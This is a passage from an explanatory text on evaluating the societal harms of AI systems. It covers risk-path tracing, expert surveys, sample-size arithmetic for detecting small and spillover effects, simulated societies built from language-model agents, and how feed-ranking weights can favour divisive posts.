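A product affects society through the people who use it, and evaluators can collect evidence on the product, its users and society at the same time. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) calls these three levels capability, human interaction and systemic impact. These levels match the three degrees of context that Rauh and colleagues used to sort evaluations.

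Weidinger and colleagues trace misinformation through each level. At the capability level, evaluators check how often a model's statements agree with reliable sources. But a false output may fool nobody (their example is a video of a cat scuba diving), so evaluators also need to judge how believable it is.

At the level of human interaction, experimenters show people the material and test whether they believe it and whether it changes their views or behaviour. They also need to check whether people begin to doubt things that are true. Even a sensible remedy can have side effects. Some research suggests that labelling certain items as fake makes the unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

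At the systemic level, researchers look for changes in public trust or measure how much false synthetic material is circulating. Weidinger and colleagues also describe a study of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that compared activity in places with different levels of access to a generative AI system.

So the worry about misinformation becomes three successive questions, about accuracy, belief and trust. For the comment tool, evaluators would first check whether drafts are accurate and faithful to what the resident typed. They would then ask whether she recognises her own view in the draft and whether she sends more comments than she otherwise would. Finally, they would look at the agency's queue and whose comments influence its decisions. A good result at the capability level could worsen the systemic result, since more people will use a tool that writes well.

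Weidinger and colleagues warn that large-scale adoption can cancel an effect found in a small pilot. A pilot of the comment tool could instead miss a harm that appears only at scale. If 100 residents tried the tool and each sent one extra comment, the five staff would need only half a day more, and the tool would appear harmless.

Researchers who study a system after its release get results late and often struggle to show what caused what. A sudden policy change that gives some places a technology before others can help, but researchers then have to make strong assumptions about how the change led to the outcome. Forecasts come earlier but leave much uncertain. Researchers can forecast which jobs AI will affect without knowing whether the people in them will become more productive or lose their work. Similarly, they can forecast that the agency will receive 50,000 comments without knowing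 whether it will hire more staff, filter the comments or restrict who can send them.

### Estimating each link

Assessors often have to judge a system before there is evidence of its systemic effects. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that rose to prominence during the Apollo programme and that nuclear engineers also use. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers write out the chains of events that could end in disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, and estimate how likely and severe each one is.

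Their version covers systems that work. They distinguish hazards of incompetence, where a system seems to try to do something people want and fails, from hazards of competence, which they describe as "succeeding at something we don't want". They expect hazards of competence to cause the greater harm and consider them harder to assess.

Wisakanto and colleagues break each path into six elements. They don't discuss public comments, but their scheme could describe the overload path like this:

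- **Source aspect:** the model can write varied and convincing text.
- **Hazard close to the source:** anyone can produce a full comment in minutes.
- **Intermediate steps:** comments multiply, the queue outgrows the staff, and the agency adds filters or fees.
- **Propagation operators:** these are the mechanisms that carry or enlarge a risk between steps. The main one here is accumulation, since each comment is harmless and 50,000 together are not.
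- **Hazard close to the harm:** the agency decides without hearing from people who would have commented successfully before.
- **Terminal aspect:** the part of society that suffers, in this case public institutions.

Assessors can build such a path by forward chaining, from what the system can do to what might follow, or by backward chaining, from the harm to its possible causes. Backward chaining is a good way to find rival causes. An assessor who starts from "the agency did not hear from tenants" might arrive at the comment tool, but might also arrive at a notice that nobody saw or a deadline in the middle of August.

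The estimates become less reliable as the path moves into society. An engineer may have records of how often a valve sticks, but there are no such records of how often agencies respond to a flood of comments by charging fees. Wisakanto and colleagues allow for quantitative models where data exist and purely qualitative analysis where a path is new or very uncertain. They describe structured expert judgement as the most common approach for steps that take place in society. The experts draw on whatever evidence there is, such as historical parallels and social science, and choose from bands of likelihood and severity. The bands are deliberately broad because an exact probability for something unprecedented would give a false impression of precision.

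When members of a team disagree, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates. The procedure favours the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating risk. This is defensible in a safety assessment, but it makes the result a cautious figure rather than the team's best guess. The method also favours breadth over depth, because "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. When the paper appeared, the workbook for applying the method was an early version that had only begun user testing.

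The record assessors have to keep may be more valuable than their estimates. For each path, they write down their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, the known uncertainties, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. If they assumed that agencies would charge fees, a critic who thinks agencies would hire more staff instead can find that assumption and challenge it.

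### Choosing which paths to study

An imaginative team can write dozens of paths for one product but will have time to study only a few. Expert opinion is one starting point for choosing them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can change their minds. The study ran from September to November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

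The study covered 24 risks. Experts estimated the severity only of those they had relevant knowledge of, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that current practices continued and once on the assumption that governments and organisations made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. The two questions produced different lists:

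| Highest mean severity if current practices continue (scale of 1 to 5) | Most often among an expert's top three concerns |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, 3.49 | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics, 3.49 | Power centralisation, 23.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49 | Disinformation and influence, 22.1% |
| Power centralisation, 3.47 | Loss of consensus reality, 21.6% |
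| False information, 3.44 | Dangerous capabilities, 21.6% |

Only 0.05 points separate the top five risks by severity, so their order means very little. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have seemed more salient, or that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about.

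On severity, the experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. On which groups and industries were vulnerable, they tended to agree about the extreme cases but not the moderate ones. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, so better evidence could settle it, but they see disagreement about who is responsible as largely a matter of values. An assessor with a limited budget should spend it on the empirical disagreements.

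Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Some categories overlap. The severity scale put very different outcomes on the same level, so "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers did not ask the experts how easily each risk could be reduced.

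An assessor looking for structural harms needs to sort the list before using it. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation clearly belong, but weapons and cyberattacks mostly involve malice, and false information, as the study defines it, mostly involves systems that get things wrong. The list has no separate category for overloaded public offices. An assessor can use the ranking to catch a large risk that the team forgot, but not to determine which paths matter for a particular product. The comment tool probably wouldn't come near the top of a list of catastrophes, but it may still deserve study because agencies can count their comments, the research would be fairly cheap, and somebody could act on the results.

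A team can also check for gaps by asking who would be accountable for each harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms using a decision tree modelled on the fault trees of safety engineering. The branches depend on whether one identifiable group is primarily accountable for the technology, whether that group expected a major effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, and whether it meant to harm anyone. If a single company made the comment tool and expected it to do only good, the harm would count as "worse than expected". If the company foresaw the overload and carried on for profit, the harm would count as wilful indifference. If many companies made such tools, nobody in particular would be accountable, and the harm would count as diffusion of responsibility. If all of a team's paths lead back to one careless company, the team has probably overlooked harms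 caused by diffusion of responsibility.

### When a good story passes for evidence

The main danger in tracing a path is that it can be convincing without being true. Critch and Russell illustrate their categories with stories they label as fiction. In one, employers use an algorithm to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. Some rejected applicants can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look right. Critch and Russell cite research for the link between unemployment and crime. A reader who knows that this link is sound may start to believe the others, which are invented.

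Each step added to a path is another thing that has to happen, so a longer path is less probable, even though the detail often makes it feel more realistic. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole path has only about a 33 per cent chance. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a long, vivid account as more probable than a short one. The harm itself may still be likely, because other paths may also lead to it.

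Stories of harm also tend to leave out people's ability to adapt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the view that societies will adjust to AI without special intervention, as institutions eventually did to the printing press and the internet. They reply that societies may have much less time to adjust now, and that AI may weaken the institutions that would have to adjust. Both positions are plausible, but neither is enough to predict what will happen at a particular agency, so the assessor should include adaptation in the path as a possible outcome. For example, the agency might ask residents to vote on short statements about night flights, which is much harder to flood than an open comment box.

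Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest using simulations to study such cases before they occur. Researchers could simulate the comment process with AI agents acting as citizens and find the volume at which officials can no longer pick out useful comments. This could expose a mistake in the arithmetic or reveal an unnoticed threshold. But as the paper warns, the simulated citizens inherit the biases of the models that generate them, so researchers still need to compare the results with what real people do.

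The best protection is to write the path so that it can turn out to be wrong. Before looking at any data, the assessor gives each link a prediction and describes a result that would count against it. For the overload path, with illustrative thresholds and 30 working days for reading, the predictions might look like this:

| Link | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Residents send more comments | Within a year, proposals attract at least twice as many comments as similar proposals in places without the tool | Numbers are similar in both places, or the rise began before the tool came out |
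| Staff fall behind | Decisions come later once a proposal attracts more than 6,000 comments, the most that five staff can read in 30 days | Decisions come on time and staff still read every comment |
| The agency raises barriers | It adds fees, longer forms or automatic filters after the queue grows | It adds none, or had planned them before the rise |
| Some people lose their say | The agency cites fewer comments from individuals without professional help | The number holds steady or rises |

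The assessor also has to avoid treating every outcome as evidence of harm. If they take a long queue to mean that the agency is overloaded, and a short queue to mean that it is filtering people out, no observation could count against the path. To prevent this, the assessor should describe a good outcome in advance, such as the agency making its decisions on time with no group of residents less likely to get a hearing than before.

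The misreading path could be right even if the overload path is wrong, and researchers can test part of it before anyone releases a tool. They could give officials pairs of comments that make the same points, one in plain language and one polished by an AI tool, and ask which writer seems to know more and care more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research suggesting that writing style often sways reviewers even when the factual basis is weak, which gives some reason to expect officials to favor the polished comments. If officials rated both versions the same, the case for misreading would be much weaker.

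## Measuring small effects spread over a whole population

With written predictions, an assessor knows what to look for, but finding it can still be hard because many structural harms would consist of diffuse effects. These are too small to notice in one person but matter when summed over a population. For example, a news feed might make every voter very slightly colder towards the other party.

### The randomised product test

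Technology companies already have a good method for measuring small effects, called the A/B test. Software randomly assigns each user to either the current product or a new version, then compares the results. According to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*, a medical study that borrows the method, large companies such as Amazon and Google run tens of thousands of these experiments a year, and most customers don't notice.

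Group A, which keeps the old version, shows what would have happened without the change. Because chance alone decides who gets the new version, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their results differ by more than chance can explain, the new version caused the difference. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* gives the example of testing a new algorithm for ranking a news feed against a control group that stays on the old one. Companies mostly use these tests to improve their services, but they could also ask both groups how warmly they feel towards the opposing political party. Researchers have measured political attitudes this way in experiments on Facebook and X.

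The method can miss a structural harm if the effect is too small for the test to detect, or if it reaches both groups and so cancels out when they are compared.

### How many people a small effect requires

Researchers usually express the size of an effect, *d*, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people differ from one another. If people rate the opposing political party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.02 is half a point.

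Two conventions determine how many people a study needs. At 5 per cent significance, a product with no effect would cause a false alarm in one study out of 20. At 80 per cent power, a real effect of the chosen size would show up in four studies out of five. Each group then needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

The 1.96 means that researchers accept a measured difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 times its typical chance error, in either direction. The 0.84 adds enough margin for four studies in five to reach that threshold. The 2 accounts for chance error in both groups' averages. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives this formula and the common rule of thumb that rounds 15.68 up to 16.

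Detecting an effect of 0.02 requires 39,200 people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out, so an effect of 0.01 requires 156,800 people per group. A big company can log that many people's clicks without much trouble, but persuading people to answer questions about their political opponents is much harder, even for the 78,400 needed across both groups to detect an effect of 0.02.

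A large sample also doesn't protect against bias. Suppose that 1 per cent of group B, each two standard deviations more hostile than average, are too fed up to answer the survey. The average hostility of those who remain falls by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is enough to hide the effect the researchers were looking for.

### When a small effect matters

An effect of 0.02 standard deviations can matter a great deal when an outcome depends on crossing a threshold. Suppose that hostility in a country of 50 million adults follows a bell curve, and that people more than two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3 per cent of adults, are willing to threaten an opponent. If everyone's hostility rises by 0.02 standard deviations, about 55,000 more people become willing to do so. In an evenly split referendum, a shift in opinion of the same size would change the result from 50 per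 cent to about 50.8 per cent. These figures are illustrative and assume that everybody moves by the same amount.

Small effects can also build up. A shift of 0.02 that persists and recurs every year becomes 0.2 after a decade, while one that fades within a week may never accumulate. Researchers can't distinguish the two with a month-long test.

An average may also hide a large effect on a few people. An average shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that 1 per cent of users moved by two standard deviations and nobody else moved. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how an American database of adverse events helped to reveal one such effect, heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. No such database exists for political hostility, so an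 assessor has to decide beforehand which groups to examine separately.

In other cases the effect is trivial, though multiplying it by the population can make it sound alarming. Multiplying makes sense only for things that add up across people, such as lost hours with friends. If 50 million people each feel half a point colder towards a party, nobody experiences the total of 25 million points, and the shift matters only if it changes what some of them do.

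The guide to early-stage experimentation suggests choosing the smallest effect that would matter in practice, at least when there are no earlier results to go by. With a million people in each group, a test can detect an effect of 0.004, so statistical significance alone is little evidence that an effect is important.

### When the effect reaches the control group

Enough people can solve the problem of small effects, but they can't solve the problem of spillover. A spillover is an effect of the system on people who do not use it, or on users through other people's use. A simple equation shows the difficulty:

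outcome = *a* + *b* × (own use) + *g* × (share of the population using)

Here *a* is the outcome when nobody uses the system. "Own use" is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, so *b* is the effect of a person's own use. The effect of living among users is *g* times the share of the population who use the system.

Suppose that *b* is 0.01 and *g* is 0.10, both in standard deviations of hostility, and that a company gives a new feed to a random half of the population. Users end up at *a* + 0.01 + 0.05 and non-users at *a* + 0.05. The measured difference is therefore 0.01. But if everybody adopts the feed, hostility rises from *a* to *a* + 0.11, an increase eleven times the measured difference. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 0.01 more precise.

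The ordinary test relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, part of which is that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. When other people's treatment also affects the outcome, the standard methods can be wrong by any amount, according to *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022).

These tests can even show the wrong direction of effect. With the public comment tool, *b* could be a benefit of 0.05 to the resident who uses it, and *g* could be a loss of 0.08 from the longer queue. The test would then show a benefit, although full adoption would leave people worse off by 0.03.

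Much of what makes a harm structural falls in *g*. Suppose angry posts do well under the new feed, so a party's press office starts writing angrier speeches. Television carries the speeches to users of both the new and old feeds, and to people who have never had an account. Both groups in the test become more hostile, so comparing them cancels out the change. The same happens when newspapers rewrite their headlines to suit the feed. If the party responds to the system's reach, its response counts as an effect of the share of the population using the system, even though no user passed anything on to a neighbour.

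A small trial of the feed, like a small pilot of the comment tool, may not produce this response at all. A party might rewrite its speeches only once half the voters see the feed, and then *g* would not be the constant assumed in the equation. The problem is harder with governments. If a surveillance system makes one rival state more nervous, researchers have no population of similar rivals to divide into groups, which is one reason they use wargames.

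### Randomising whole communities

One remedy is to randomise towns instead of people, so that everyone in a treated town gets the new feed and everyone in a control town keeps the old one. The difference in outcomes between treated and control towns then includes both *b* and the part of *g* that spreads within a town, through channels such as conversations with neighbours and the tone of the local paper.

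Researchers can also separate the two. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, randomised villages to different doses, meaning different shares of households that would receive the programme, and then randomised households within each village. Applied to the feed, this design allows three comparisons:

- A user and a non-user in the same town differ by *b*.
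- A non-user in a treated town and a resident of a control town differ by *g* times the share of users in the treated town.
- A user in a treated town and a resident of a control town differ by the sum of those two effects.

If half of a treated town uses the feed and *g* is 0.10, the town's non-users should be 0.05 more hostile than people in a town without the feed.

The design assumes that spillover stays inside communities, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference. This assumption is reasonable for villages far enough apart but weak for a social network, where people may have friends in many towns. If hostility spreads from treated towns into control towns, the measured difference shrinks. A national party's speeches reach every town, so the part of *g* that comes from them still cancels out.

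Communities are also expensive in statistical terms. People in one town tend to resemble one another, so a thousand residents of one place give less information than a thousand people from all over the country. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the resemblance as the share of all variation that lies between communities. The number of people needed rises by a factor called the design effect, given in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* as

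design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the average number of people per community. With 1,000 people in each and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. The 39,200 people per group become about 430,800, or 431 communities per group.

Using bigger communities hardly helps, because at this correlation a study needs at least 392 of them, however many people live in each. This is why *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises that the number of clusters usually matters more than the number of people in them.

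| Effect in standard deviations | People per group, individual randomisation | Communities of 1,000 per group, ρ = 0.01 | Communities of 1,000 per group, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 156,800 | 1,724 | 7,989 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 431 | 1,998 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 69 | 320 |
| 0.11 | 1,296 | 15 | 67 |

The two correlations in the table come from health research. *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression*, a trial protocol from Vietnam, gives 0.01 to 0.05 as the usual range, with a median of about 0.01. Political attitudes may well cluster more strongly, since some towns vote heavily one way.

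The bottom row assumes that most of the harm comes from spillover within communities, which makes the total effect 0.11 instead of 0.01. Roughly 15 communities per group might be enough to detect an effect of that size, though with so few, one or two unusual towns could distort the result. A community trial is therefore a good way to find a large local spillover, but using one to rule out a small spillover would be very expensive.

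### Holdouts and staggered launches

A long-term holdout group is a small random share of users, perhaps 1 per cent, whom a company leaves on the old version for months or years after everyone else has moved to the new one. Comparing the two groups over time shows whether the effect of a person's own use builds up or fades, provided that people stay in the holdout and don't get a similar feature from a competitor. The comparison can't measure *g*, because holdout users live in a society where 99 per cent of people have the new version, and they hear the same speeches as everyone else.

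A staggered launch can capture more. The company releases the product to a random 10 per cent of the population, then 20, then 30, and researchers measure the average outcome across everyone at each stage, users and non-users together. In the worked example, that average rises by 0.011 with each step. If it keeps rising at the same rate, the total increase at full adoption will be 0.11. The 2022 paper on staggered rollouts shows that researchers can estimate this total effect without knowing who influences whom, which most earlier methods required.

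The method relies on assumptions about how the effect changes as more people use the product, and about what else changes over the same period. If a party changes its speeches only once half the country uses the feed, measurements taken at 30 per cent will not predict that change. Because researchers are comparing one month with another, they may also mistake the effect of an election campaign for the effect of the product. The changes between stages are also small, and detecting a rise of 0.011 with a fresh sample at each stage would take about 130,000 people per stage.

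*Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) studies designs that combine a gradual launch with randomisation by cluster. By concentrating early users in certain places, researchers could see what happens when most of a person's acquaintances have the product, long before the whole country has it. But they wouldn't see how a national party behaves when most voters have it.

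Companies sometimes launch a product country by country, which lets researchers compare whole countries, including their political parties and newspapers. Researchers have to assume that the early and late countries would have changed in the same way without the product. That is doubtful if the company launches first where it expects people to adopt it fastest.

### Bans and outages

Sometimes an event outside the researchers' control removes a system from a whole population, creating a natural experiment. A national ban is more informative about structural harm than a short interruption because it can last long enough for parties and newspapers to adjust. Researchers can in principle estimate *b* and *g* together by comparing the country with similar ones that kept the system.

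Researchers who compare a country that banned a service with countries that didn't have to assume that all of them would have changed in the same way without the ban. But governments usually have a reason for banning a popular service. If ministers block a social network during riots, the riots will affect public hostility too. Many people may also get round the ban. Even an unbiased estimate would describe the effect of removing the system, which may not be the reverse of the effect of introducing it. For example, a party that has learned to campaign angrily may continue to do so after the ban. A ban in one country is also only a single case, even if millions of people live there.

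A technical outage is more plausibly accidental, since server faults usually have nothing to do with politics. But outages tend to last only hours. They can show what people do with an afternoon without the service and perhaps how their mood changes, while parties, editors and ministries carry on as before. An estimate based on an outage therefore leaves out the slow institutional part of *g*.

### Field tests before release

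Studies of bans, outages and holdouts observe people only after a product has reached the public. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose earlier field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system in a protected test environment, in several sessions over days or weeks. Evaluators assign versions at random and, where possible, keep people unaware of which one they have. They collect surveys, logs and conversation records, and annotate what happened rather than scoring each answer as right or wrong.

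Field tests are meant to measure what the proposal calls second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using a system. They could show, for instance, that people who use a writing assistant for three weeks stop checking its facts. Field tests also make it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test, because nobody can predict the prompts of a thousand people.

*Reality Check* is a position paper, so it sets out requirements for such tests but reports no results. It acknowledges that they are slow and expensive compared with benchmarks, and that no existing institution is devoted to them. Schwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that results from even thousands of people do not automatically lead to conclusions about democracy or the economy. In terms of the equation, a field test measures *b* over a few weeks and gives some idea of why it arises. The test can barely detect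 *g*, because participants live in a society where almost nobody has the product.

### Simulated societies

In a computer simulation, researchers can give a country a new kind of social network, watch its politics adapt, and then rerun the same years without it. They can't do this with a real country, which explains the interest in building artificial societies out of language models. Social scientists have long used agent-based models, programs in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules and produce a pattern that none of them planned. In the newer version, a language model decides what each individual does.

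In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal social network of 500 such agents. Each had a written persona based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. In each of 10,000 steps, one agent chosen at random could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow somebody, with GPT-4o-mini making the choices. The agent's timeline held ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it did not.

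Over five runs, the agents sorted themselves by party. Only about 8 per cent of follower ties among Democrats and Republicans crossed party lines, which corresponds to the paper's average score of −0.84 on a scale where −1 is complete segregation. The top tenth of users held 75 to 80 per cent of all followers. More partisan agents also attracted more followers and reposts, but the correlations were weak (0.11 and 0.09).

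The researchers then tried six changes that reformers have proposed, each in a more extreme form than a real company would be likely to adopt:

- **Chronological feed:** attention became much more equal, but the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger.
- **Less prominence for popular posts:** attention became somewhat more equal, with no measurable effect on segregation.
- **More posts from political opponents:** very little changed.
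- **Priority for constructive posts:** cross-party ties rose to about 13 per cent and partisanship brought less of an advantage, but attention became more concentrated.
- **Hidden follower and repost counts:** agents followed and reposted more, but the network kept its shape.
- **Hidden biographies:** very little changed.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problem may have a more basic cause than the ranking algorithm. Reposts determine whom people see and therefore whom they follow, and those new ties determine what people see next. If this is right, a harm could persist under any ordinary ranking rule, and an A/B test of two rankings would miss it.

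Their claim that the problems arise without recommendation algorithms needs qualifying, because the basic version of the network filled half of every timeline with popular posts from strangers, which is a simple recommender. The chronological version is better evidence, since it removed this feature and the agents remained just as segregated.

The larger question is whether the agents behave like people. Larooij and Törnberg present the findings as a starting point for further inquiry. Their earlier critical survey of 35 simulations, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that many researchers relied solely on subjective judgements of whether the agents seemed believable. It also raised a problem specific to language models, which may reproduce patterns from the internet text they were trained on. Agents could form echo chambers because the model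 has learned what echo chambers look like, rather than because the simulated platform produced them.

Later work gives a more specific reason for doubt. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, used the same framework and kept the platform fixed while they removed political statements from the personas. With full personas, including lines about whom the agent loved and hated, almost no cross-party ties formed. Once they removed those lines, the party label and the past vote, but kept the agents' ideologies and political concerns, cross-party ties approached 21.5 per cent, the figure for a real network of American legislators on Twitter.

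No single version matched all the evidence. Removing only the love and hate statements brought the agents' stated feelings about the parties into line with the survey, but the agents still did not follow opponents. In versions where Democratic agents followed Republicans at a realistic rate, the agents' stated feelings were milder than the survey respondents'. Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge that legislators are also an odd benchmark for ordinary users.

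If the personas practically keep agents from following opponents, no feed design can do much about segregation, and any of the six reforms may look useless even if it would work on people. The weak results might reflect the wording of the personas more than the structure of social media. The finding about unequal attention is probably more reliable, since a chronological feed changed that inequality a great deal.

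The format of a persona can affect a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Rewriting the same persona in a different format changed the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in one model, and by only 1 point in another. They argue that researchers who want to recommend policies based on a simulation should meet the strictest standard, which is to vary the design at every level and check whether the result holds. Results can also change when researchers try to repeat a simulation, as in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), where one type of network in an echo-chamber simulation did not reproduce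 the original fall in disagreement.

Checks against human behaviour are more reassuring, though limited. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, showed feeds of 40 posts to 13,835 agents. When two of the posts were extra news items, the share of the agents' actions that involved news rose from 1.1 to 7.6 per cent. When those items were also placed near the top, it rose to 40.8 per cent. When news was added without changing its position, the agents responded in the same direction as people in an earlier field study, and by a similar amount relative to the extra news they saw. But the human study measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. There was no human data to check the much larger effect of position. The feeds also came from a fixed pool of real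 posts, so the comparison tested individual reactions and not spillover between users.

Assessors need simulations most for estimating spillover, but that is also the part of a simulation with the least evidence behind it. A simulated society is useful for discovering feedback loops that nobody had thought of, or for finding out which assumption a predicted harm depends on, but it isn't yet reliable enough to provide a value of *g*.

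### How to report that nothing turned up

A study that finds no significant effect may have ruled out a harm or been unable to detect it. Readers need two more pieces of information to tell which.

Assessors need to know the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected. Rearranging the earlier formula gives √(15.68/*n*), which is 0.056 for 5,000 people per group. If the true effect were 0.02, a study of that size would miss it about 83 per cent of the time. The range of effects compatible with the data is even more useful. If the study measures an effect of 0.01, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.05. If the assessors decided beforehand that only effects above 0.10 would matter, this is good evidence that the direct effect is too small to worry about. If an effect of 0.02 would matter, the study is inconclusive.

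Readers also need to know which spillovers the design could not detect. The report should include the share of the population using the system during the study, whether users and non-users could influence one another, and any institutions whose response would have affected both groups. It should also include the length of the study, because a political party or a newspaper may take a year to change its habits.

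An honest report of a null result for the feed might read: "Over six weeks, with 5,000 people in each group, we found no significant difference in hostility. We could reliably have detected a difference as small as 0.056 standard deviations. About 40 per cent of the country already used the feed. We could not detect changes that affected users and non-users alike, including changes in how parties campaign or what newspapers print."

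## Testing whether feed ranking polarises

The news feed in the earlier examples is imaginary, but researchers have experimented on real feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X (Twitter until July 2023). Some found that changing a feed could make people colder towards their political opponents, while others found no effect. The researchers changed different parts of the process that puts posts in order, so it helps to know how that process works before comparing their results.

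### How ranking works

When somebody opens a social media app, software gathers posts she might see and predicts how likely she is to like, answer or share each of them. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds up the results:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (share weight × chance of a share)

Some feeds score each post on the user's predicted engagement with it and put the highest-scoring posts at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) calls this engagement-based ranking. Twitter's version in April 2023 combined ten predictions, including whether the user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

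Suppose the software has to rank two posts for one reader, a photo of a rescued dog and an insult aimed at the other party's voters. Likes and shares each have a weight of 1, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score if reply weight is 1 | Score if reply weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued dog | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
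| Insult | 6% | 5% | 2% | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The dog ranks first when a reply counts the same as a like. When a reply counts for more than 3.25 likes, the insult ranks first, although the reader is still more than three times as likely to like the dog. The rule counts angry and friendly replies equally. This can put insults at the top without anyone at the company wanting that or knowing that the rule does it.

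Companies do give replies extra weight. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, discussed a file in Twitter's 2023 code that, taken at face value, made a reply worth 27 retweets and a like worth half a retweet. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026) reports that X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. With the listed weights for likes, reposts and replies, the insult would score 0.30 and the dog 0.16.

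X's rule also has negative weights, which lower a post's score if the viewer seems likely to block the author, report the post or mark it "not interested", as the trade site PPC Land explained. Suppose a rule subtracts 20 times the chance that the viewer marks a post "not interested", and this chance is 1 per cent for the insult and 0.1 per cent for the dog. With a reply weight of 5, the insult's score falls to 0.13 and the dog's to 0.24, so the dog ranks higher again. But the software makes these predictions separately for each viewer. A reader who enjoys the insult probably won't reject it, so it may stay at the top of his feed. An assessor who knows only the weight on replies therefore can't tell which post will rank higher.

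### Facebook's change in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would favour posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family, and give less space to publishers and businesses. Facebook would also continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

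Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on them to describe the point system Facebook used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

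The company also had a commercial motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually leave. The change largely worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 indicated that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, though time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users also found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

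But company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive material was spreading while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. He had a business interest in saying so, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13 per cent in the first half of 2018.

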